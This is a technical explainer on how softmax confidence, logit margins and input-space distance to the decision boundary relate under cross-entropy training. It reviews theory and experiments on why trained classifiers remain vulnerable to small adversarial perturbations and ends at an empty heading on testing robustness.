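# Classifier confidence, decision margins and adversarial robustness under cross-entropy training

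## Confidence, logit margin and distance to the decision boundary

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, usually trained by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability given to the correct class falls. These networks can be accurate on ordinary test data and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the predicted class changes. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps its correct answers under such alterations.

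How hard a classifier's prediction is to overturn depends on the distance from the input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. That distance depends on the gap between the class scores and on how quickly the scores change as the input moves. The gap determines the probability of the predicted class exactly when there are two classes, and sets limits on it when there are more. But the output for a single input does not reveal how quickly the scores change, so a probability of 0.99 does not by itself show that the prediction would be hard to overturn.

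### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For K classes a network computes K raw scores, z_1 to z_K, known as logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Confidence is the softmax probability of the predicted class. It depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor.

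Cross-entropy compares these probabilities with a target distribution q and equals −Σ q_k log p_k. A hard label puts probability 1 on the correct class y, so the loss reduces to −log p_y.

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and chooses between two classes, A and B. The logit of A is f(x) = 3x1 + 4x2, and the logit of B is always 0. At the input (1, 0.5), f is 3 + 2 = 5, so the classifier predicts A with confidence exp(5)/(exp(5) + 1) = 0.993. If A is the correct class, the cross-entropy at this input is 0.0067.

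A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measure miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by bin size. This average is called the expected calibration error. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found that the average confidence of a 5-layer network with an older design was close to its accuracy, while that of a more accurate 110-layer network was well above its accuracy. Calibration is defined by averages over ordinary inputs and doesn't measure how predictions change when an input is perturbed.

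### From the logit margin to confidence

The logit margin M is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. It is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. (Some authors start from the predicted class instead, in which case M is never negative.) To get from M to confidence, divide the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(z_y) and take the reciprocal, a step that also appears in a proof in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026):

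1/p_y = 1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_y), summed over all classes j other than y

With two classes there is a single term in the sum, exp(−M), and so

p_y = 1/(1 + exp(−M))

which is the sigmoid function of M. With K classes whose other K − 1 logits are all equal, every term is exp(−M), and

p_y = 1/(1 + (K − 1) exp(−M))

Real networks rarely produce equal runner-up logits. The largest runner-up still contributes exp(−M), and each of the others contributes between 0 and exp(−M), so for a given margin the confidence lies between the K-class formula and the sigmoid. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proves an inequality for a smoothed version of the logit margin, from which the same limits follow.

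These limits can be far apart. A logit margin of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993 with two classes. If all the rival classes are tied, the same margin gives 0.943 with ten classes and only 0.13 with a thousand. Conversely, a confidence of 0.9 in a thousand-class problem can come with any logit margin from about 2.2 to about 9.1. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to logit margin when comparing tasks with different numbers of classes, and it is safer to compare the margins directly.

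### Distance in input space

If the logit margin is M and every logit changes by less than M/2, the prediction stays the same, because the correct logit falls by less than half the gap and its nearest rival rises by less than half. *FragileFlow* (2026) contains a short proof. An attacker, though, controls the input, so the relevant quantity is the input margin, the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. This is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the set of points where the top two logits tie. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish the two margins and warn that a larger logit margin need not come with a larger input margin, although the two tend to rise together in many adversarially trained networks.

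A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The L2 norm is straight-line length. The L-infinity norm, the most common choice in work on images, is the largest change to any single coordinate, such as one pixel value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the stated norm. A distance or budget is meaningless without its norm, because the same input has a different margin in each norm.

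Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. Ideally it would equal the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose input margin exceeds ε. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compared the two shares at a budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. They estimated input margins with an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. The average difference over their models was 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

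Many robust accuracy figures are measured with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient of the loss to increase it, moving the input back inside the perturbation budget after each step. PGD requires access to the network's gradients, and it can end at a correctly classified point even when an adversarial example exists nearby.

Adversarial training applies the same attack during training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), PGD perturbs the training inputs, and the optimiser then updates the weights using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed inputs.

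Since any attack can miss the smallest adversarial perturbation, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and an input margin estimated by attack is an upper bound on the true margin. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows how loose such a bound can be. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, its attack changed the prediction with perturbations averaging 0.19% of the image's L2 norm. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much. Part of this difference arose because the one-step attack used a single step size for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, but the one-step attack alone would still have greatly overestimated the distance to the boundary.

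High accuracy on clean inputs does not imply that those inputs lie far from the decision boundary. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) trained a keyword classifier with cross-entropy on top of Wav2Vec2 Large, a pretrained speech network. Its accuracy was 95.2% on clean inputs but 5.5% under adversarial perturbations 30 decibels below the signal, which is about 3% of the recording's L2 norm. They counted an input as robust only if it survived all four of their attacks. On a hardened version of the same classifier, this stricter count gave an accuracy of 67.4%, while the individual attacks left accuracies between 68.4% and 79.5%.

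### The ratio of margin to slope

The input margin of a deep network has no usable closed form, and computing it exactly is intractable in general. There is, however, a first-order estimate that connects it to the logit margin. Let g(x) = z_y(x) − z_j(x) be the gap between the correct class and one rival class j. The boundary between the two classes is where g = 0. For a small perturbation δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

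so that reaching the boundary requires ∇g(x)·δ = −g(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can achieve: |∇g·δ| is at most ‖∇g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some δ always attains this limit. Dividing through gives the smallest perturbation of the linearised problem, and taking the closest rival gives the estimate:

input margin ≈ min over j of (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖_q

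*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives this formula for every Lp norm with p ≥ 1. The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker's perturbation. The dual of L2 is L2, and the dual of L-infinity is L1, the sum of absolute values.

Under an L-infinity constraint, an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε. Moving each one by the full ε in the direction that lowers g reduces g the most, by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. This sum gets large in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the average absolute slope of g were 0.1 per value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 would be enough to remove a logit gap of 9.6, which corresponds to a confidence above 0.9999 in a two-class network.

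The formula is exact for a linear classifier because the expansion has no error. In the example, the gradient of f is (3, 4) everywhere, with an L2 norm of 5 and an L1 norm of 7. The score is 5, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 5/5 = 1 and the L-infinity distance is 5/7, or about 0.71. The nearest boundary point in L2 is (0.4, −0.3), where 3(0.4) + 4(−0.3) = 0. In L-infinity, subtracting 5/7 from both coordinates brings the score to zero.

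With more than two classes, the rival with the second-largest logit might not have the nearest boundary. Suppose one rival trails by 2 and its gap has slope 1, while another trails by 5 and its gap has slope 10. The logit margin is 2, but the rival that trails by 5 has the nearest boundary, at a distance of 0.5. The formula therefore divides each gap by its slope before taking the minimum.

For a network the formula is an approximation, and it can be badly wrong. Suppose the logit of class A in the example is tanh(3x1 + 4x2) instead of 3x1 + 4x2. Since tanh is zero only at zero, the decision boundary stays where it was, and the true L2 distance from (1, 0.5) is still 1. But the score at that point is now 0.9999 and the slope is only about 0.0009, so the first-order estimate is roughly 1,100. Anyone relying on gradients at the test inputs would conclude that robustness had increased about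 a thousandfold, when it had not changed.

A derivation in *Neural Expansion* (2026) shows where the error enters by keeping the remainder that the linear expansion drops. Along a fixed direction, the exact distance to the boundary is (g + r)/s, where s is the rate at which g falls at the starting point and r is the linear prediction's error at the boundary. In the hyperbolic tangent example, r is about −0.999 and cancels nearly all of g. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) gives a safer version of the relation, in which the score is at most the distance to the boundary times the largest slope within that distance. In the example, the largest slope is 5, at the boundary, so the distance must be at least 0.2, which is correct but pessimistic. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that a proven limit on the slope, called a Lipschitz constant, turns the same inequality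 into a guaranteed radius.

The accuracy of the estimate for real networks depends on how far away the boundary is. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) tested it on five-layer networks with ReLU units (which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero), following the output along the gradient from 200 test points to find where it crossed zero. The linear prediction was typically accurate even in a network of 938 parameters, and it improved up to the largest network, which had about 6.4 million. These networks had only ten inputs, however, and the points were ones on which two trained networks disagreed, so they lay between the two networks' boundaries. For image classifiers, by contrast, Xu and colleagues call the estimate at the clean input inaccurate, and Ding and colleagues note that defences built on it had not achieved strong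 robustness. The attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues partly avoids the problem by repeating the linear step. It moves to the estimated boundary, computes new gradients there and continues until the class changes, but it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying every logit of a classifier by the same positive number c leaves the input margin of every input unchanged, in every norm. The boundary between classes y and j is the set of inputs where z_y = z_j, and c·z_y = c·z_j holds at exactly the same inputs. The order of the logits also stays the same everywhere, so no prediction changes. This argument is exact and holds for any network. The first-order formula gives the same result because c cancels from its numerator and denominator.

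Rescaling does change the confidence. In the expression for 1/p for the predicted class, each term exp(z_j − z_y) is below 1 and rescaling raises it to the power c, so as c grows, the sum shrinks and the confidence rises. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the two extremes: as c approaches zero, the probabilities become uniform, and as c grows without limit, all the probability goes to the top class if there is no tie. For the example at (1, 0.5), multiplying f by 0.1 and by 10 gives the following.

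| Multiplier | Logit margin | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Slope (L2 norm) | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 1 | 5/7 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 5 | 1 | 5/7 |
| 10 | 50 | 1 − 2×10⁻²² | 2×10⁻²² | 50 | 1 | 5/7 |

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.8 can change the prediction in all three versions, and an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can change it in none. The versions do differ in calibration. Because they make identical predictions, they have the same accuracy on inputs whose original score is 5, so at most one of their confidences on those inputs (0.62, 0.993 and almost 1) can match that accuracy. Someone could therefore improve or worsen a classifier's calibration without changing its robustness.

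Training can easily produce this kind of change. Mousavi and colleagues point out that scaling up the last layer's weights and biases widens every logit gap and lowers the cross-entropy on correctly classified inputs without moving a boundary. In some architectures, scaling all the weights has the same effect. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network as homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. A five-layer ReLU network without biases is homogeneous with power 5, so doubling every weight multiplies the logits by 32 and moves no boundary.

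*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) observes that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the distance to the decision boundary at a hidden layer without changing any classification. The paper normalises its margins for this reason. Unless the scale of the features is fixed, rescaling can inflate a margin measured in feature space just as it can inflate a logit margin.

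An objective has to move the boundary to improve robustness, but some movements only shift the risk from one class to the other. Adding 2.5 to the logit of A in the example raises the score at (1, 0.5) to 7.5 and the L2 distance to 1.5. But it reduces the distance for an input of class B at (−1, −0.5) from 1 to 0.5. Changing the weights from (3, 4) to (4, 3) instead increases both distances to 1.1, since the scores become 5.5 and −5.5 and the slope is still 5. The confidence at (1, 0.5) rises only from 0.993 to 0.996. The tenfold rescaling raised it more without increasing the distance.

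The slope can also limit robustness more than the margin does. Mousavi and colleagues first trained the speech network so that attacks moved its internal features less, and fitted the classifier with ordinary cross-entropy as before. The movement fell by 82% on average over four tasks, and robust accuracy on the keyword task rose from 5.5% to 62.2%. They then kept the speech network fixed and widened the classifier's margin in feature space, which raised robust accuracy to 67.4%. Most of the gain came from reducing the slope, though the order of the two steps may have influenced how much each contributed.

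A loss therefore changes robustness only if it changes the ratio of logit margin to slope. A training objective improves robustness for all classes if it raises this ratio for inputs of every class, with the slope measured along the whole path to the boundary. An objective can increase confidence, lower cross-entropy and widen the logit margin without raising the ratio.

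## What cross-entropy with hard labels does to confidence and margins

Cross-entropy depends only on the logits, not on how steeply they change with the input. With hard labels, widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers the loss, so confidence keeps rising throughout training on data the network can fit. The loss does not specify where the decision boundary lies between training examples. Many weight settings fit the same data, and the boundary depends on which one the optimiser approaches.

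### Why the logits keep growing

For one example with target distribution q, cross-entropy equals log Σ exp(z_k) − Σ q_k z_k. Its derivative with respect to a single logit is

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − q_k

which is the probability minus the label. Under a hard label this is p_y − 1 for the correct class and p_j for every other class j. Finite logits give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so these derivatives are never zero and neither is the loss. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient, keeps pushing the correct logit up and the others down, however high the confidence already is.

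All examples share the same weights, so their gradients can cancel. If two identical images carry different labels, the loss on the pair is lowest when each label gets probability 1/2, and the logits settle at finite values. But training data are separable if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. Multiplying all the logits at that setting by a number above 1 lowers the loss on every example, so no finite logits minimise it. Large networks can usually separate their training data. As Lyu and Li (2019) point out in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, image classifiers can fit even randomly labelled training sets. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, and smoothed labels each give the objective a finite optimum.

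The logit margin M grows more slowly as training continues. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to M has magnitude 1 − p_y, which is about exp(−M) once M is large. If M rises at a rate proportional to exp(−M), then exp(M) rises at a constant rate, and M grows like the logarithm of training time. Each tenfold increase in training time therefore adds about 2.3 to the margin and divides 1 − p_y by ten. A classifier that reaches a confidence of 0.993 after 1,000 steps would reach about 0.9993 after 10,000 and 0.99993 after 100,000. Lyu and Li prove a similar rate for homogeneous networks, whose logits scale with a fixed power L of the weight norm. The norm grows like (log t)^(1/L), so the logits grow like log t.

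Larger logits also increase the loss on misclassified examples. Doubling the logits of a two-class network lowers the loss by at most 0.0067 on a correctly classified example with a margin of 5, but raises it from about 5 to about 10 on a misclassified example with a margin of −5. The loss on held-out data can therefore rise while accuracy holds steady or improves. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) argues that continuing to train can be worthwhile even then, because the decision boundary can still improve.

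### The boundary of a linear classifier

With two classes, let f be the difference between the two logits and y = ±1 the label, so that y·f(x) is the logit margin. If f(x) = w·x, the L2 distance from x to the boundary is the logit margin divided by ‖w‖. Soudry and colleagues prove that on separable data, gradient descent makes ‖w‖ grow without limit, while the direction of w converges to the direction that maximises the smallest of these distances over the training set. This is the maximum-margin separator, which a support vector machine finds by minimising ‖w‖² subject to a logit margin of at least 1 on every example.

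The shape of the loss explains the result. Each step adds to w a sum of training inputs, signed by their labels and weighted by 1 − p_y, which is close to exp(−M). An example with a margin of 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a margin of 20, and the disparity widens as all the margins grow. Eventually, only the examples nearest to the boundary (the support vectors) affect the direction of w. If the gradient instead fell off as a power of M, the relative weight of two examples would stay the same as the logits grew. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Savarese and colleagues, 2018) proves that the convergence holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, and fails for losses with heavier tails.

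The margin converges very slowly. According to Nacson and colleagues, with a fixed step size, the gap between the margin and its limit shrinks at a rate of 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the gap therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. For linear models with an exponential loss, they improve the rate to log(t)/√t by increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks.

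Even in this favourable case, the distance tends to a fixed limit set by the data as confidence tends to 1.

### How the bias term can spoil the margin

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues concerns classifiers without a bias term, whose boundary passes through the origin. A common way to include a bias b is to append a constant 1 to every input and treat b as one more weight. Gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² in the limit, and so maximises distance to the boundary in a space that includes the appended constant. An attacker can change only the original inputs, and for those the resulting boundary can be far from the best one. Nar and Sastry (2019) argue in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* that readers of the earlier result have widely overlooked this difference.

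Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, quantify the loss of margin. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the two classes are separable and that all training points share the same coordinate Δ_k along each of several perpendicular directions. They scale the learned w and bias B so that the gap between the two classes, measured by w·x, is 2. If γ is the best achievable margin, cross-entropy leads to a margin of at most

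1 / √(1/γ² + B² Σ Δ_k²)

The proof uses the optimality conditions for minimizing ‖w‖² + b², which require the component of w along each shared direction to equal BΔ_k, even though that direction cannot help distinguish the classes. These components lengthen w, which increases the slope without widening the logit margin.

Two points are enough to show the effect. Suppose class A contains only the point (11, 1) and class B only (9, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line x1 = 10, at a distance of 1 from both. Separating the points with logit margins of 1 requires w1 = 1 and w2 + b = −10. Since the second coordinate is 1 for both points, w2 and b receive identical updates at every step, and in the limit both equal −5. The weight vector w = (1, −5) has length √26, so the margin is 1/√26, or about 0.20. Changing (11, 1) to (11, 1.2) is enough to put it on the boundary.

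Small changes to the set-up have large effects on the limit. The best achievable margin is 1 in every row of the table.

| Set-up | Limit of w | Limit of b | L2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points (11, 1) and (9, 1) | (1, −5) | −5 | 0.20 |
| Same points, centred on their mean | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Original points plus (−20, −2) in class B | (1, −5) | −5 | 0.20 |
| Second coordinate 10 instead of 1 | (1, −0.99) | −0.099 | 0.71 |
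| Original points, bias learning rate 100 times higher | (1, −0.099) | −9.9 | 0.995 |

Centring restores the full margin for the two points, but not in general. With the third point added, the data already have a mean of zero, yet the limit is as bad as before because the new point lies too far from the boundary to influence it. Nar and Sastry make this argument in general form. Their version of the theorem depends only on the support vectors, which are unknown until training has finished.

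Nar and colleagues also infer from the formula that the margin is likely to get worse as the data occupy fewer dimensions, since the sum then contains more terms. The theorem doesn't establish that lower dimension always means a smaller margin, because B changes too. In the example, B² Σ Δ_k² equals 100S/(1 + S)², where S is the sum of the squared shared coordinates. This is largest at S = 1 and falls as S grows beyond 1, so a shared coordinate of 10 reduces the margin less than a shared coordinate of 1. The theorem does establish that cross-entropy can leave a margin far below the best one on low-dimensional data.

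### Low-rank features and differential training

Nar and colleagues apply the result to networks by treating the last layer as a linear classifier whose inputs, or features, are the outputs of the penultimate layer. These features tend to occupy few dimensions. In a four-layer convolutional network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, they lay in a two-dimensional subspace after training by gradient descent with momentum. When the researchers used the Adam optimiser or batch normalisation instead, 20 of the 84 dimensions still accounted for almost all the variance. If the margin in feature space is small, small changes to the features can flip the prediction. The size of the image change needed to flip it also depends on how strongly the features respond to changes in the image.

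Their remedy, differential training, applies the loss to differences between examples of opposite classes. For a linear classifier it minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−w·(x_i − y_j)))

over all pairs of a point x_i from one class and a point y_j from the other. Any coordinate that the two classes share cancels in the subtraction. In the two-point example the only difference is (2, 0), so w2 never receives an update. Gradient descent then converges to the true maximum-margin direction, and a bias chosen afterwards places the boundary midway between the classes.

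Nar and colleagues found that applying the logistic loss to feature differences did not produce a large input margin in neural networks, and they suggest that the layers computing the features may have become too steep. They replaced the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the output difference of each pair towards 1. They suggest, as a partial explanation, that gradient descent on a squared error is more likely to end at a function with a small Lipschitz constant. A target of 1 also stops the output difference from growing without limit.

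They tested the squared version on CIFAR-10 images of planes and horses. Both networks classified all the training images correctly, and test accuracy was 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with differential training. Under PGD, the cross-entropy network failed at small perturbations. The differentially trained network kept most of its correct answers until the perturbations became large, with almost equal robustness on training and test images. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave a similar ranking.

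This evidence is weaker than the curves make it appear. Both attacks came ready-made from a public toolbox and follow the network's gradients. If the new loss had caused gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but gradients no longer lead an attack to them, the curves could have looked the same even if the boundary had not moved. The task also had only two easily distinguished classes.

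The experiment does not isolate cross-entropy as the cause either, because the new objective both paired examples and used a squared error. Pairing examples under a logistic loss did not give a large input margin. Nar and Sastry later trained a four-layer network on the same two classes with a squared error but without pairs, and its margins on test images were small, as they were with cross-entropy. If the gain from differential training is real, it seems to need both changes.

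### Margins in parameter space

For a homogeneous network, the counterpart of the linear theorem concerns θ, the vector of all layers' weights. Lyu and Li define the normalised margin as the smallest logit margin on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, so scaling up the weights does not change it. They analyse gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and it converges to the normalised margin.

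The direction of the weights also approaches a solution, in a limited sense, of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The limit is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum but may not be even a local optimum.

Longer training raises the normalised margin in practice, but slowly. In a convolutional network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits with a constant learning rate, the margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Lyu and Li used a schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which brought the loss below 10^−800 and raised the normalised margin to about 0.0012.

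They suggest that longer training may also improve robustness. For fully connected ReLU networks, the normalised margin is a lower bound on the L2 distance from a training example to the decision boundary, and in their experiments longer training noticeably increased L2 robustness on both training and test images. But the distance need not increase when its lower bound does, and bounds as low as these still allow the boundary to be very close to the data. A small weight norm means a gentle slope in a linear classifier, but a network with a hidden layer can have a small total weight norm and still be a steep function of its input.

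### Robust networks that training does not reach

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that maximising the margin in parameter space can favour non-robust networks. They consider ReLU networks with biases and one hidden layer of any width, trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) or the exponential loss until they classify every example correctly. The training inputs have d coordinates and length √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size, and every pair of inputs is nearly orthogonal. Each class must make up at least a fixed share of the data.

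A robust network exists for such data. It has one hidden neuron for each training example, with weights pointing towards that example and a negative bias that keeps the neuron inactive on all the others. A small perturbation then affects only one neuron, and flipping the prediction takes a perturbation of order √d. No network could be robust to perturbations of a larger order, because the examples are only about √d apart.

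Gradient flow doesn't converge to this network. At every KKT point of the margin problem, a perturbation of order √(d/m) flips the prediction, where m is the number of training examples. The perturbation is a scaled sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its label. Up to sign, the same perturbation works for every training example and every network to which gradient flow might converge.

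The paper gives an example with d training inputs, half in each class, where each input has √d in a different coordinate and zero elsewhere. The robust network uses the weights 2x_j/d and a bias of −1 for neuron j. A second network uses the weights x_j/d and no bias. Both give every training example a logit margin of 1, but the second does so with smaller weights, so margin maximisation favours it. Without the negative bias, each input is at the threshold where all the other neurons begin to respond, so a perturbation that moves slightly towards every input of the opposite class activates half of the network at once.

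With d = 10,000, the robust network has a slope of 0.02 at a training input, and flipping its prediction takes a perturbation of length at least 50. In the second network, the slope in the worst direction is about 0.71, and a perturbation of length about 1.4 reaches the decision boundary. The two networks have identical confidences on the whole training set, but their input margins differ by a factor of about 35.

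The theorem requires the number of training examples, m, to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where d is the input dimension and p is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs. Even if the inputs are orthogonal and have 3,072 values each, like CIFAR-10 images, this allows only 1,024 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. An extension allows more data if only a limited number of examples have the smallest margin, but there is no guarantee in advance that training will produce this outcome.

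Experiments by Vardi and colleagues suggest that the effect also occurs outside the limit. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, with d between 100 and 1,000, until the loss was below 10^−30. A single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predictions for all examples whose margins were within 10% of the smallest, and these made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so the experiments could not show how a network that has learned a real pattern behaves on new data.

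Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, address both restrictions. Their data come from k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The training set may be far larger than d, and the results concern test inputs. They prove that gradient flow leads to a network that classifies new inputs accurately, and that a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips most of its predictions. A network with one neuron per cluster would be as accurate, and flipping its predictions would take a perturbation longer than √d/8. Their assumptions still limit k to about √d when the centres are random and each cluster is as wide as its centre is long, and to about d when the clusters are tight and the centres exactly orthogonal.

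The data in this setting are also linearly separable with high probability. Adding up all the cluster centres, signed by class, gives an accurate linear classifier, but its slope is of order √(k/d), so a perturbation of order √(d/k) can flip its prediction. The trained network is fragile for the same reason. It combines evidence for all the clusters even when the input belongs to only one, so an attacker can add a little false evidence for each of the others.

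### Changing the activation, the labels or the optimiser

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent leads hidden neurons to represent averages of cluster centres, which makes the network vulnerable to perturbations against the averaged direction. They report the same averaging in experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and suggest that more detailed supervision can improve robustness. Training with binary class labels does not reward the network for distinguishing the clusters within a class.

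The architecture can also prevent the merging. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version. Neurons then tend to align with the centre of a single subclass rather than with a mixture, and the paper proves that the resulting classifier is both accurate and robust. In its experiments on real datasets, networks with the new activations were much more robust than ReLU networks. The proof and experiments cover only shallow networks, so they don't show whether the change would help the deep networks in common use.

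The optimiser determines which norm of the weights stays small. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich et al., 2024) extends the theorem of Lyu and Li to steepest descent in any norm. These methods include coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, and sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and closely resembles Adam. Each method approaches a KKT point of a margin-maximisation problem in its own norm.

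For a linear classifier, the choice of optimiser changes how far an attacker has to move an input to reach the decision boundary. Suppose the training data are (3, 4) in one class and (−3, −4) in the other, and the classifier has no bias. Gradient descent ends with weights proportional to (3, 4), coordinate descent with (0, 1) and sign descent with (1, 1). The L-infinity distances to the boundary are 3.57, 4 and 3.5, although all three methods minimise the same loss. Coordinate descent maximises this distance because it limits the L1 norm of the weights, which determines how much an L-infinity perturbation of a given size can change the classifier's output. In deeper networks, the norm covers the weights of all layers, so it no longer corresponds directly to a distance in input space.

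Results for Adam itself are mixed. Tsilivis and colleagues cite a proof that Adam has the same limit as gradient descent in homogeneous networks. They also cite a later analysis of linear models in which Adam, without the small constant it uses for numerical stability, behaves like sign descent.

### Input margins measured during training

The theorems describe a limit that practical training never reaches. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues measured how margins change during training. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks with cross-entropy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For the Fashion-MNIST network whose curves they discuss in detail, they used DeepFool after every epoch to estimate the input margins of 1,000 training and 1,000 test images in the L2 and L-infinity norms.

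Before training, images lay very close to the decision boundary. The average margin jumped after the first epoch and then declined, steeply at first and more gradually later. Margins did not differ significantly between training and test images. The boundary kept moving closer to the images as the network became more accurate, even after error rates were low. Misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their margins also shrank.

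A better attack than DeepFool might have found smaller margins, possibly by a different factor at each epoch. But the known weakness of linear estimates does not seem to explain why the estimated margins fell. Mickisch and colleagues describe their attack as linearising the class probabilities, which flatten out as confidence rises. As in the hyperbolic tangent example, flattening makes the boundary look further away than it is, so on its own it would have made the estimates rise.

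Mickisch and colleagues find evidence against two explanations for the decline in margins, overfitting and limited network capacity. Overfitting should have raised the test error, but the test error was still falling while the margins fell. The networks also had the capacity for larger margins, since adversarial training of the same architectures kept the average margin relatively high and greatly reduced the decline.

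These measurements are hard to reconcile with the gains in robustness that Lyu and Li observed. The difference in training time may explain part of the disagreement. Lyu and Li's theory applies only after the network has fitted every training example, and their MNIST runs lasted 10,000 epochs. Mickisch and colleagues plot only the first 40 epochs, but they state that their findings persist in longer runs. Their results do not support the idea that lower cross-entropy means a more distant boundary in training of ordinary length.

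### How much of the fragility comes from the loss

The best direct evidence against cross-entropy comes from a two-dimensional problem. Nar and Sastry trained the same two-layer network on the same points from six random initialisations, once with cross-entropy and once with a squared error. The decision boundary was much closer to the data with cross-entropy in all six cases. Only the loss differed, so it caused the smaller margins in that problem. But the advantage of the squared error did not carry over to unseen photographs of planes and horses. Nar and colleagues also write that poor margins are not unique to cross-entropy and that other well-known losses will probably fail too.

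Several results suggest that margins and robustness also depend on parts of the training procedure other than the loss. In the two-point example, a higher learning rate for the bias raises the margin from 0.20 to 0.995 with the same loss. Adversarial training usually also uses cross-entropy, but it largely prevented the decline that Mickisch and colleagues measured. The theorems on fragile networks depend on the activation function as much as on the loss.

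When the data form tight clusters, the training examples contain enough information for a robust classifier. Frei and colleagues note that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is accurate in this setting and needs perturbations of order √d to fail. The structure of the data still affects the trained network's robustness, because the perturbation needed to make the network misclassify an example shrinks as the number of clusters grows.

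Hard-label cross-entropy thus directly causes confidence to grow without limit, and is one of several factors that together determine where the decision boundary lies. Replacing it will reliably change the confidences, but whether the boundary moves away from the data depends on the architecture, optimiser and training inputs used with the new loss. How much each factor contributes in deep image classifiers is still unknown. The proofs that trained networks are fragile cover only networks with one hidden layer and L2 perturbations, whereas most claims of improved robustness concern much deeper networks under L-infinity attacks.

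## How to test whether a change of loss made a classifier more robust

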